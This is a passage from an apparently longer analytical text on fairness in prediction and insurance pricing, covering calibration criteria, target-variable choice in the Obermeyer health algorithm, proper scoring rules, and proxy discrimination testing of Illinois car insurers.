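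Baumann and Loi give a positive argument for calibration, limited to private insurance. They treat a premium as buying the insurer's promise to cover the customer's losses, and they measure the value of that promise by the customer's expected claims. If the men who pay 800 a year have twice the expected claims of the women who pay 800, the women get half as much for the same money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same price.

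The criterion they defend, called sufficiency, is slightly weaker than calibration. It requires men and women who pay the same premium to have the same average claims, but those claims need not equal the premium. An insurer may therefore add expenses and profit, or charge some customers more because they are willing to pay more, as long as average claims at each premium remain the same across groups.

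They reject requiring equal error rates because that requirement compares customers by what happened to them. Insurance exists so that people who suffer a loss don't bear it alone. Charging customers by outcome would defeat that purpose, and a driver who went nine years without an accident would owe nothing for those years.

Baumann and Loi reject group parity because it conflicts with treating people of equal risk alike. Suppose group A has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, and group B has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If people with the same risk must pay the same price, the two groups can have equal average premiums only if everyone pays the same price. Baumann and Loi think a private insurer cannot charge a single price without losing its low-risk customers, a problem known as adverse selection.

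An advantage of sufficiency is that a regulator can test it from claims records, by grouping customers by premium and checking whether the men and women in each group had similar average claims. But the test needs a lot of data. Suppose men have a 6% chance of a 10,000 loss and women paying the same premium have a 6.6% chance. The regulator would need records of about 26,000 men and 26,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Dolman and Semenovich warn that the test may be impossible for rare but very large claims. Baumann and Loi add that a model can pass the test while overcharging some members of a group and undercharging others.

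The main weakness of Baumann and Loi's argument is its assumption that private insurance needs no risk solidarity, which many critics of risk-based pricing dispute. If the companies' mortality figures were correct, the life insurance prices of 1881 would pass their test, because Black customers received smaller benefits that were more likely to be paid. Charging Black and white customers a single price would fail it, because white customers would get a lower expected payout for the same premium.

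Baumann and Loi accept that a state may have a duty to make healthy people subsidise the care of sick people, and that it may use its power to do so. They also say that responsibility for risk would sometimes require low-risk people to subsidise those who are not fully responsible for being at high risk. Their argument therefore helps an insurer choose a statistical test only after someone has decided, on other grounds, that its customers owe each other no subsidy.

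### How far group requirements move prices

Anyone who wants to restrict risk-based prices needs to know how far those prices would have to change. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich analyse this question in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (October 2026). In their model, each customer has a risk price, such as expected claims. The insurer sorts customers into classes and charges each class one premium. It may then add surcharges to some classes and give rebates to others, as long as these cancel out on average.

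They examine two requirements. The first limits how much the mix of protected groups may differ between an insurer's classes, so that a customer's class reveals little about their sex or ethnic origin. The second, which they call exact compensation, requires each group to pay its own average risk price, so that no group gains or loses overall from how the insurer forms the classes.

Hansen and colleagues proved that if an insurer charges everyone exactly their risk price, the mix of groups must differ between classes by at least a certain amount. This minimum is zero only if risk prices and group membership are statistically independent. They also derived a lower bound on how far prices must depart from risk if the insurer has to keep the difference below the minimum.

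An invented motor insurance market illustrates the results. It has eight risk prices, from 88 to 116, and three groups of equal size with average risk prices of 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. The table shows what happens as the insurer merges neighbouring prices into fewer classes. The typical departure is the square root of the average squared difference between a customer's premium and their risk price.

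| Price classes | Typical departure | Average effect on groups 1, 2 and 3 | Typical departure after exact compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.99 | +0.20, +0.03, −0.23 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 2.90 | +0.47, +0.01, −0.49 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 4.36 | +1.07, +0.05, −1.12 | Impossible |

Merging classes makes them more alike in their mix of groups, but here it also makes the lowest-risk group pay more than its expected cost and the highest-risk group pay less. With three or four classes, surcharges and rebates can remove these average overpayments and underpayments with little further loss of accuracy. They cannot do so with two classes, because two premiums cannot match the separate averages of all three groups.

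The insurer then has to choose between imperfect options. Making the effects on the three groups as similar as possible leaves the worst-affected group paying 0.14 too much on average. Minimising the harm to the worst-affected group reduces this to 0.11 but makes the effects slightly more unequal. The options also depend on the population used to balance the transfers. When Hansen and colleagues kept four classes but gave the groups different sizes in that population, exact compensation became impossible, though each group could still pay the same small average surcharge of 0.06.

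Exact compensation is much less demanding than group parity, because a group with higher risks still pays more under it. To equalize average premiums, group 1 would have to pay an average of 3.49 more than its risk prices, group 2 would have to pay 0.73 more, and group 3 4.23 less. If the insurer could adjust each group's prices by a separate amount, the typical departure from risk prices would be about 3.2, compared with about 8.5 under one price for everybody.

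The two requirements can also conflict with each other, as a simple example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose two equally large groups have average risk prices of 90 and 110, and the insurer divides people into two equally large classes. The first class contains 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, and the other class contains the rest. If the insurer charges the first class 80 and the second 120, each group pays its own average risk price. If a regulator requires the classes to be more alike, with a split of 55% and 45%, the insurer can achieve the same averages only by charging the first class nothing and the second 200.

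## Choosing the outcome to predict and the penalty for error

The theorems about calibration and error rates apply only after someone has chosen an outcome to predict and a way to measure error. A defender of accurate prediction can argue that neither choice has to favour anyone. The best version of that argument comes from a 1950s debate about whether scientists must make value judgements.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

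In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose tests make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus and that a batch of ball bearings for roller skates has no defects. We might reasonably accept the ball bearings and reject the vaccine.

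Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. The harm from a mistake depends on how people use a hypothesis, and we cannot tell that from the hypothesis itself. A physician might give the vaccine to a child, and a vet might give it to a pet monkey. If a scientist accepts or rejects the vaccine for both uses, that decision may be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard does not solve the problem, because it would be too strict for the monkey.

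Suppose a safe inoculation brings a benefit of 1, and a contaminated one does harm of 999 to a child and 9 to a monkey. Inoculation is then worthwhile for the child only if the vaccine is more than 99.9% likely to be safe, and for the monkey only if it is more than 90% likely. If the evidence supports a probability of 99%, a scientist who reports that figure helps both the vet, who should inoculate the monkey, and the physician, who should not inoculate the child.

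This is the best philosophical defence of prediction as a neutral objective, because it is compatible with Rudner's point that decisions require value judgements. It requires only that people with different values can use the same probability, and that reporting the probability does not change it. Omniprediction is a mathematical form of the same idea. A model that outputs probabilities does the job Jeffrey assigned to scientists.

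Jeffrey admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. He also admitted that it does not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who settles on a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. That answer works less well for a company, which has to release one trained model rather than another, than for a person, who can simply have a degree of belief.

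### The debate about machine learning

Later philosophers looked for value judgements in the decisions scientists make before they arrive at a probability. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, cites Heather Douglas, who argued in 2000 that scientists also risk error when they accept data and methods, and Daniel Steel, who argued that probabilities depend on such decisions. Karaca applies this to models that sort people into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. The data are compatible with many models, and the modeller has to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error during training. The Prindle Institute (2021), an ethics centre, explains in its summary that a modeller can weight errors differently or equally. Weighting them equally treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

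Jeffrey could reply that Karaca's models go too far by sorting people into classes, and that they should report probabilities instead. Johnson (2023), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that this kind of reply fails because values affect the inferences of machine-learning programs, as well as the data and the final decisions. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds part of Johnson's argument too quick. The more useful question is whether values give engineers reasons for particular design choices, since it is trivially true that someone's values led to a project and that the project affects people. Sterkenburg points out that engineers also have reasons that concern only how to learn well from data, but concludes that they cannot act on these reasons without making other value judgements.

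People also have to decide whether a model predicts well enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, governments may miss chances to help people, but if they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that do not work. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* similarly defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

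None of this shows how much the value judgements matter. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that they affect estimates of uncertainty in climate science, and another philosopher, Parker, replied that he had exaggerated their influence. Their influence is easier to measure in machine learning, because researchers can change one design choice and compare the results.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

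The target variable is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

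Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' medical records and insurance claims from the following year. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

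The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore fair by the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

The results were different for illness. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia than white patients with the same score. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

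Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but poverty, travel, work and distrust of doctors can still keep people from getting treatment, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. The algorithm correctly predicted that hospitals would spend less on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

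They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what share of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
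|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target variable. Accuracy therefore cannot determine which of the three is best without first choosing which target to measure it on. The differences in accuracy are modest, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

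### Mistake or value judgement?

A defender of neutral prediction could call the original choice to predict costs a simple mistake. The hospital wanted to find people who needed care, but the algorithm's maker gave it a prediction of costs. On this view, the programme's purpose determines the right target variable, and no further value judgement is needed.

This is partly right, and it explains why the problem was fixable. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try a target that combined health with costs, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

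But the programme was also meant to save money, and costs are a reasonable target variable for that purpose. Even someone who cares only about health has to decide how to measure it. A count of chronic conditions gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. The sickest patients may not be the ones extra care would help most, and predicting the benefit would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme.

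Jeffrey's physician and vet both wanted to know whether the vaccine contained active virus, but a hospital's finance director and its nurses want to know different things about the same patient. A company could extend Jeffrey's solution to this case by reporting separate probabilities for several outcomes. But someone would still have to decide which outcomes to record and which predictions the programme should use.

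The hospital's doctors, who made the final decisions, corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. So leaving the final decision to doctors does not necessarily undo the effects of choosing a particular outcome to predict.

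### When more information makes predictions worse

Later researchers treated the choice of target variable as a general source of error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check of whether a model's target is a suitable measure of patients' health outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing a less biased target variable from several, and reports a test on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available health data.

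Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that extra information can make predictions worse when the target variable differs from the outcome that matters. For example, suppose police arrest people for half of all offences in one district and a quarter in another. If one person from each district has three past arrests, we can estimate that the first committed 6 offences and the second 12. Suppose also that the number of offences a person commits tends to move halfway back towards an average of 8.

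| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated past offences | 6 | 12 |
| Expected future offences | 7 | 10 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A model that predicts arrests using data that includes the district will correctly give the first person the higher score, although the second is likely to commit more offences. A model without the district data will give them the same score, so it will predict arrests less accurately but will not rank the two people in the wrong order for offending.

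Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding a feature to a model can worsen its predictions of the real outcome. For models whose predictions vary linearly with the feature, this happens if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is positively related to the recorded outcome and negatively related to the real one, or the reverse. If the recorded outcome differs from the real one only by random error, more information generally helps, as most modellers assume.

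They also tested this on artificial records, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitate the real hospital data. Two models predicted future costs. One used 128 facts about current health, and the other added past costs, age, sex and race, for a total of 150. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients.

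This limits the argument that better predictions cannot hurt anyone who uses them, because better predictions of the target variable can be worse predictions of what the user cares about. The problem is also hard to check for, since people usually choose a substitute outcome when they lack good records of the real one. In the criminal justice part of their study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offences because nobody had a complete record of them.

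### Claims paid and losses suffered

Insurers face a similar problem because they record the claims they pay rather than the losses people suffer. Some people do not claim for a loss because they do not know what their policy covers, cannot manage the paperwork, or fear that their premium will rise. Insurers also reject some claims.

Suppose the residents of two districts each lose an average of 1,000 a year to floods. Insurers pay 900 of this for each resident in the first district and 600 in the second, so an accurate model of claims will predict 900 and 600. These are the right figures for an insurer that wants to cover its payments. If it charged everyone 1,000 because their losses are equal, residents of the second district would pay 400 more than they receive on average.

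The same figures would mislead a city deciding where to build flood defences. The first district would appear 50% riskier, although the floods do equal damage in both. If insurers began to reject more claims from the second district, a model trained on the new records would rate its residents as even safer.

Claims can also be the wrong outcome to predict when a regulator moves money between health insurers based on their customers' predicted costs. If some patients cost less because they have trouble getting care, an insurer will receive less for covering them. The payment matches what the insurer spends on them now, but it is too little to treat them as well as other patients with the same illnesses.

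### Two measures of accuracy

People who agree on the outcome still need a measure of accuracy to train a model or compare it with others. Two of the most common are the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability, and the logarithmic score, or log loss. If q is the predicted probability of an event, the scores are as follows, and lower is better.

| | The event happens | It does not happen |
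|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Logarithmic score | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Absolute error is not proper, because a forecaster who believes that rain has a 30% chance can expect an error of 0.42 by reporting 30% but only 0.30 by reporting zero.

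The two proper scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 2% and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.96 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 9.2.

### Schervish's theorem

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish explained what such differences mean for decisions. The driver in the earlier example could pay 600 for a device that would prevent a crash costing 10,000. The device is worth buying if the chance of a crash is above 6%, so the driver's threshold is 0.06. If we count the 10,000 loss as 1, buying the device when there would have been no crash wastes 0.06. Not buying it when there is a crash costs 0.94, because the driver loses 1 but saves the 0.06 price of the device. In general, for someone with a threshold of c, a needless precaution costs c and a missed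 one costs 1 − c.

Now suppose that people with every threshold between 0 and 1 rely on the same forecast q. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below q has taken a needless precaution. Adding up their costs gives

∫₀^q c dc = q²/2

If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q has missed a useful precaution, for a total loss of (1 − q)²/2. Doubling these totals gives the Brier score. If we instead weight the loss at each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)) before adding up the losses, we get the logarithmic score.

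Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule, apart from some irregular ones, is a weighted sum of decision errors of this kind, and that the rules differ only in the weights. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) loosely compares this to how a Fourier transform breaks a signal into simple waves. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), Shuford and others found a formula of this type in 1966, and Schervish later recognised that it describes decisions with different penalties for error.

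The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 50% a weight of 4, a threshold of 1% a weight of about 101, and a threshold of 0.1% a weight of about 1,001. The logarithmic score therefore puts much more emphasis than the Brier score on decisions in which a precaution costs either very little compared with the loss or nearly as much as the loss.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally when they are measured as probabilities. Flores and colleagues note that the logarithmic score also does so when thresholds are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of c/(1 − c). Equal weighting therefore does not make the Brier score the neutral choice, because which score weights thresholds equally depends on the scale someone chooses.

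### Two models that each win once

The choice of score can change which model counts as more accurate. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and the true rate of a harmful event is 2% in the first and 50% in the second. Model A underestimates the risk in the first group, and model B underestimates it in the second. A model's excess loss is the difference between its expected score and the expected score of the true rates.

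| | True rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 2% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Second group | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Excess Brier loss | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0113 |
| Excess logarithmic loss | 0 | 0.043 | 0.024 |

The excess Brier loss for each group is (q − p)². Model A's only error is 0.0199, which gives 0.0004 when squared and 0.0002 when averaged over both groups. Model B's only error is 0.15, which gives 0.0225 and then 0.0113. The excess logarithmic loss for each group is

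p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is 0.086 for model A in the first group and 0.047 for model B in the second. Averaging over both groups halves these figures. Model A is more accurate by the Brier score, and model B by the logarithmic score.

Each model leads a different group to skip a worthwhile precaution. Suppose the event causes a loss of 10,000. For someone in the first group, a precaution that costs 10 prevents an average loss of 200, so skipping it leaves them 190 worse off on average. Model A estimates the average loss at only 1, so people who trust it will skip the precaution. For someone in the second group, a precaution that costs 4,000 prevents an average loss of 5,000, so skipping it leaves them 1,000 worse off on average. Model B estimates the average loss at 3,500, so people who trust it will skip this precaution.

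If people face equal numbers of these two decisions, model A does less harm. If the cheap precaution comes up more than about five times as often as the other decision, model B does. An insurer that charged each model's predictions as premiums would probably prefer model A, because it would lose 199 on each customer in the first group under model A, but 1,500 on each customer in the second group under model B. A hospital that wanted to prevent a rare but fatal complication with a cheap drug would have good reason to prefer model B.

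In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. Both models score 74% on this measure, because both predict "no" for everyone in the first group, which is right 98% of the time, and any single answer for the second group is right half the time. The measure uses a single threshold of 50%, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to analyse 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that more than half of the papers at two of the conferences reported this measure. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% the logarithmic score. Developers make a similar choice when they decide how heavily to penalise language models for wrong guesses.

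### Choosing the weights openly

Some researchers recommend choosing the weights to suit the decisions people will make. Doctors deciding whether to order a biopsy might consider only thresholds between 5% and 20%, and critics of the Brier score have objected that it includes thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of both scores that average over a chosen range of thresholds. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that predict whether they will complete a task. It adjusts the weights so that a score can penalise overconfidence more heavily, because an overconfident agent may not hand a problem over to a person in time.

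This is more difficult when groups of users have different decision thresholds. Averaging their thresholds can leave one group with a poor guarantee, so Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, derives the weights that give the best guarantee for the worst-served group. In two experiments with artificial data, these weights improved the guarantee but did not always produce better predictions. A developer also has to decide whether to protect the worst-served users or do as well as possible on average, which is a familiar question about fairness.

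### What perfect forecasts would settle

A defender of neutrality has a good reply to the two-model example, which is that both models are wrong. A model that gave the true rates of 2% and 50% would beat them under every proper scoring rule that has a unique best forecast, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern, people who chose different rules would get the same predictions. The choice of rule therefore affects only how a model departs from the true rates, and doesn't reflect any disagreement about what those rates are.

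As models improve, the choice of score matters less overall, because the excess loss shrinks towards zero under both. But the two scores still weight errors differently. For small errors, the excess logarithmic loss is approximately (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so a very small error at a true rate of 2% counts about 13 times as much as an equal error at 50%, while the Brier score counts them the same.

Perfect forecasts would also leave open which outcome to predict. Even if unlimited data had let the hospital algorithm predict costs perfectly, it would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were. No scoring rule can correct this, because every rule compares predictions with the recorded outcome, which here was cost.

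Someone also has to choose the population. Everyone in the hospital study had insurance, and a perfect model of insured patients may be wrong about uninsured people, since the same medical record may mean something different for a person who rarely sees a doctor. Someone has to choose the features too. A forecast that also uses a driver's mileage will score better under a proper scoring rule, but the better score does not settle whether an insurer should be allowed to collect the mileage.

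Finally, developers have limited data, so they have to choose which errors to correct. Suppose a company's model predicts 0.01% for the first group and 35% for the second, and the company can afford to collect only enough data to correct one of these errors. A company that uses the Brier score will correct the second group's prediction, which produces model A, while one that uses the logarithmic score will correct the first group's, which produces model B.

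## Machine-learned insurance prices and their regulation, since 2017

For most of the twentieth century, a car insurer knew little about a customer beyond the answers on an application form. Insurers can now also use credit records, driving data from a phone and photographs of a property, and analyse them with models that find patterns no actuary specified. Critics worry that such models will end the sharing of risk, and that insurers using them can charge people more because of their race or sex without recording either.

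### New data and new models

American car insurers began using credit-based insurance scores in the 1990s. These scores use a person's credit report to predict insurance claims rather than missed loan payments. Insurers later began monitoring driving through a device in the car or a phone app, which records measurements such as speed and acceleration that they use to adjust the premium.

Insurers have long relied on generalised linear models (GLMs) to turn such data into prices. These models usually multiply a base price by a separate factor for each trait. Many insurers also use boosted trees, which add up a large number of simple rules and so pick up combinations of traits. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2025) found that boosted trees predicted more accurately than a GLM but increased the measured disparities.

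*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, September 2026) reviewed proposals to use foundation models in insurance pricing. These models learn general patterns from broad data and are then adapted to particular tasks. They can turn a photograph or a claim note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for use in a pricing formula. In one study, street-view images improved predictions of how often homes have claims for sewer backup and water damage. But on French and Belgian car insurance data, a foundation model for tables did not consistently beat GLMs or boosted trees, and it needed much more computation.

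### Has pricing become individual?

Insurance pricing has become more fine-grained, but it still depends on group averages. In 2020, Barry and Charpentier reviewed research on driving data and concluded that the expected shift from pricing classes to pricing individuals had not happened. Blier-Wong notes that safer drivers are more likely to volunteer for monitoring and that people may drive more carefully while monitored, so a model trained on their records may not suit unmonitored drivers.

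Prices also still depend heavily on where the customer lives. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) analysed quotes from 34 car insurers in 923 Illinois ZIP codes, which ProPublica had published in 2017. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Her average quote was $482 a year in ZIP codes where most residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere.

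Even with a perfect forecast of everyone's risk, the insurer would still bear most of the uncertainty. In the earlier example of four groups of drivers, replacing the single price with a separate price for each group reduces the average squared error by only 1.4%, so chance solidarity is almost unchanged. But the separate prices end risk solidarity between the groups, because rural older drivers no longer transfer 100,000 a year, a sixth of all premiums, to urban young drivers.

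A small gain in accuracy can therefore move a lot of money. A household's premium may rise even though the danger to its house has not changed, because a model detects a difference that insurers previously missed.

There is less evidence on whether finer prices have made insurance unaffordable. Huang's *When algorithms set your premium* reports on a June 2026 workshop where the economist Benjamin Keys described research showing that sophisticated insurers in wildfire zones picked the safest houses and left the riskier ones to their competitors. Speakers also said that about 70% of insured American homeowners lack enough cover to rebuild after a total loss, and that the problem is worst among low-income households in places with high climate risk.

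Those figures do not show that finer pricing is to blame. Some people are underinsured because they misunderstand their policies, and 56% of Americans wrongly believe standard home insurance covers floods. Better models can also widen access, for instance by identifying well-defended houses in an area insurers had refused to cover.

### Charging for a trait the model never sees

Suppose members of group A cost an insurer 1,000 a year and members of group B cost 600, wherever they live. Group A makes up 80% of customers in the north, 20% in the south and half overall. The law forbids using group membership, so the insurer deletes that column from its data and trains a model on location alone.

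The most accurate price is then 920 in the north (0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 600) and 680 in the south. Location does not affect anyone's costs and is only a proxy for group.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *What is Fair?*, write μ(X, d) for the expected cost of a person with permitted traits X in group d. Deleting the group column gives the price

μ(X) = Σ μ(X, d) P(d | X)

where P(d | X) is the share of group d among people with those traits. Their adjusted price replaces that share with a fixed weight P*(d), which is the same for everyone:

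μ*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) P*(d)

If the weights match the whole population, each group counts for half and the price is 800 in both places.

| | Expected cost | Price without group data | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | 1,000 | 920 | 800 |
| Group A, south | 1,000 | 680 | 800 |
| Group B, north | 600 | 920 | 800 |
| Group B, south | 600 | 680 | 800 |

The location-based price is more accurate, with an average squared gap between price and expected cost of 25,600, compared with 40,000 for the adjusted price. The location-based price also brings each group's average payment closer to its cost. Group B overpays by 128 on average under the location-based price and by 200 under the adjusted price.

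An insurer that charged 800 everywhere would lose 120 on each northern customer and earn 120 on each southern one. A rival could win the southern customers by charging them 700, so the adjusted price could last only if the law required every insurer to use it.

But a member of group B in the north pays 240 more than a member of group B in the south who costs the insurer the same, only because the first person has more neighbours from group A. Someone who thinks that people should not pay for their group will see this as a way around the ban, while someone who thinks the ban exists only to stop insurers from recording people's group, or openly sorting by it, can accept the location-based price. Comparing the prices' accuracy cannot settle this disagreement, because both are less accurate than the prices of 1,000 and 600 that the law prohibits.

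In this example the adjusted price seems fairer, because location adds only information that the law excludes to the forecast. Real cases are harder, because location may also reflect traffic, theft or other causes that the insurer has not measured. Lindholm and colleagues warn that these unmeasured causes make it hard to determine what a permitted trait contributes by itself.

Average adjusted prices can still differ between groups. If northern traffic added 100 to everyone's costs, the adjusted prices would be 900 in the north and 800 elsewhere. Group A would pay 880 on average and group B 820, because more of group A lives in the north. Lindholm and colleagues prove that prices can be free of proxy discrimination in their sense and still violate all three of the most popular group fairness criteria. Prices can also satisfy a group criterion while discriminating directly.

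More accurate data can remove proxy discrimination. In the earlier example where mileage explained why men crashed more than women, the full model and the model without sex would both produce the adjusted price. A ban on intrusive data can therefore make proxy discrimination worse by forcing a model to rely on cruder variables.

### Choosing the adjustment

Insurers also have to choose the weights. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the population's group mix the "most natural choice" but allows others, such as weights that make total premiums match total claims. Suppose group A costs 1,200 in the north and 1,000 in the south, while group B still costs 600 in both. Equal weights give prices of 900 in the north and 800 in the south. The average price is then 850, but the average customer costs 880. Raising group A's weight to 56%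 increases the prices to 936 and 824, which covers the shortfall.

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another method, which gives different prices again. It changes the probabilities behind the forecast until the price no longer responds to the protected trait. In the paper's numerical example, customers with the riskiest behaviour pay more than even the accurate price for men, who cost more to insure than women.

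All of these corrections require the insurer to know how costs differ by group, so it has to obtain information it must not use to set an individual's price. Many insurers avoid collecting such data. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) studies how to estimate the adjusted price from records that protect customers' privacy.

Foundation models make it harder to know what to correct. A photograph taken to assess a roof may also show expensive cars, and the wording of a claim note may reveal someone's first language. Blier-Wong points out that another model might recover a trait from an embedding even when researchers have failed to.

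### How auditors test for proxies

An auditor can test whether a variable is a proxy by fitting two statistical models to an insurer's prices, one without the protected trait and one with it. For example, if the effect of location shrinks when the auditor adds race, location was standing in for race. Huang and Hooker found that the usual margin of error for this comparison is wrong because it treats the two results as independent, although both come from the same prices. This error makes real proxy effects look like chance.

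None of the 34 Illinois insurers failed the test with the usual formula, but all 34 showed a statistically significant proxy effect with a corrected one. For 16 of them, the effect also exceeded 10%, a threshold that Huang and Hooker describe as their own judgement.

Huang and Hooker compared prices across ZIP codes after adjusting for average claims costs and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. Prices were $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly minority ZIP codes, depending on the insurer. The insurance industry has objected that a statewide measure of claims costs is a poor substitute for each company's own estimate of risk. Huang and Hooker accept that the data have limits and present the results as an illustration of their method rather than a judgment of any company.

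The proxy test would not detect a proxy in the prices of 920 and 680. Location completely explains those prices, so adding group to the model changes nothing. An auditor with claims records would find the proxy, because location's apparent effect in a model of costs falls from 240 to zero when group is added.

The insurer would pass the price comparison if the regulator accepts location as a legitimate factor, because the two groups pay the same within each place. Without adjusting for location, group A pays 144 more on average, which is 18% of the average price and well above the 5% gap that Colorado's draft rules would allow.

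Huang and Hooker would also shift the burden of proof to the insurer. Under an ordinary significance test, an insurer with few customers may pass merely because there is too little data to reveal a difference. Under their proposal, an insurer would pass only if the data showed that any difference was within a tolerance fixed in advance.

### Why credit scores remain controversial

In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission reported that credit-based scores predicted car insurance claims, and that race explained only a small part of their predictive power. It also found that Black and Hispanic customers were more likely to have low scores. On this evidence, the scores produce a clear disparity between groups but relatively little proxy discrimination.

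The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied how American policymakers debated these scores. Insurers argued that using the scores was fair because they predicted losses. Policymakers wanted to know why the scores predicted losses, and objected to treating someone who had missed payments after a divorce or an illness like someone who was careless with money. Many states now require insurers to make exceptions for such events. In a national survey published in 2021, Kiviat found that Americans drew strong moral distinctions between types of data even when she told them that the data predicted claims. They considered whether the information was logically connected to driving and whether it grouped together morally different people.

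Philip Barlow, of the District of Columbia's insurance department, told the 2026 workshop that his office had wanted to ban credit scores. The office became less sure after it obtained insurers' claims data and found that claims were in line with premiums. According to Huang, Barlow still thought insurers could explain the "statistical why" of their models but not always the "rational why".

Even if an insurer's forecasts are right, an explanation helps people judge whether a pattern will last and whether customers could reasonably have avoided the risk. Whether patterns would last was also in dispute in the 1880s.

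### Accuracy or welfare

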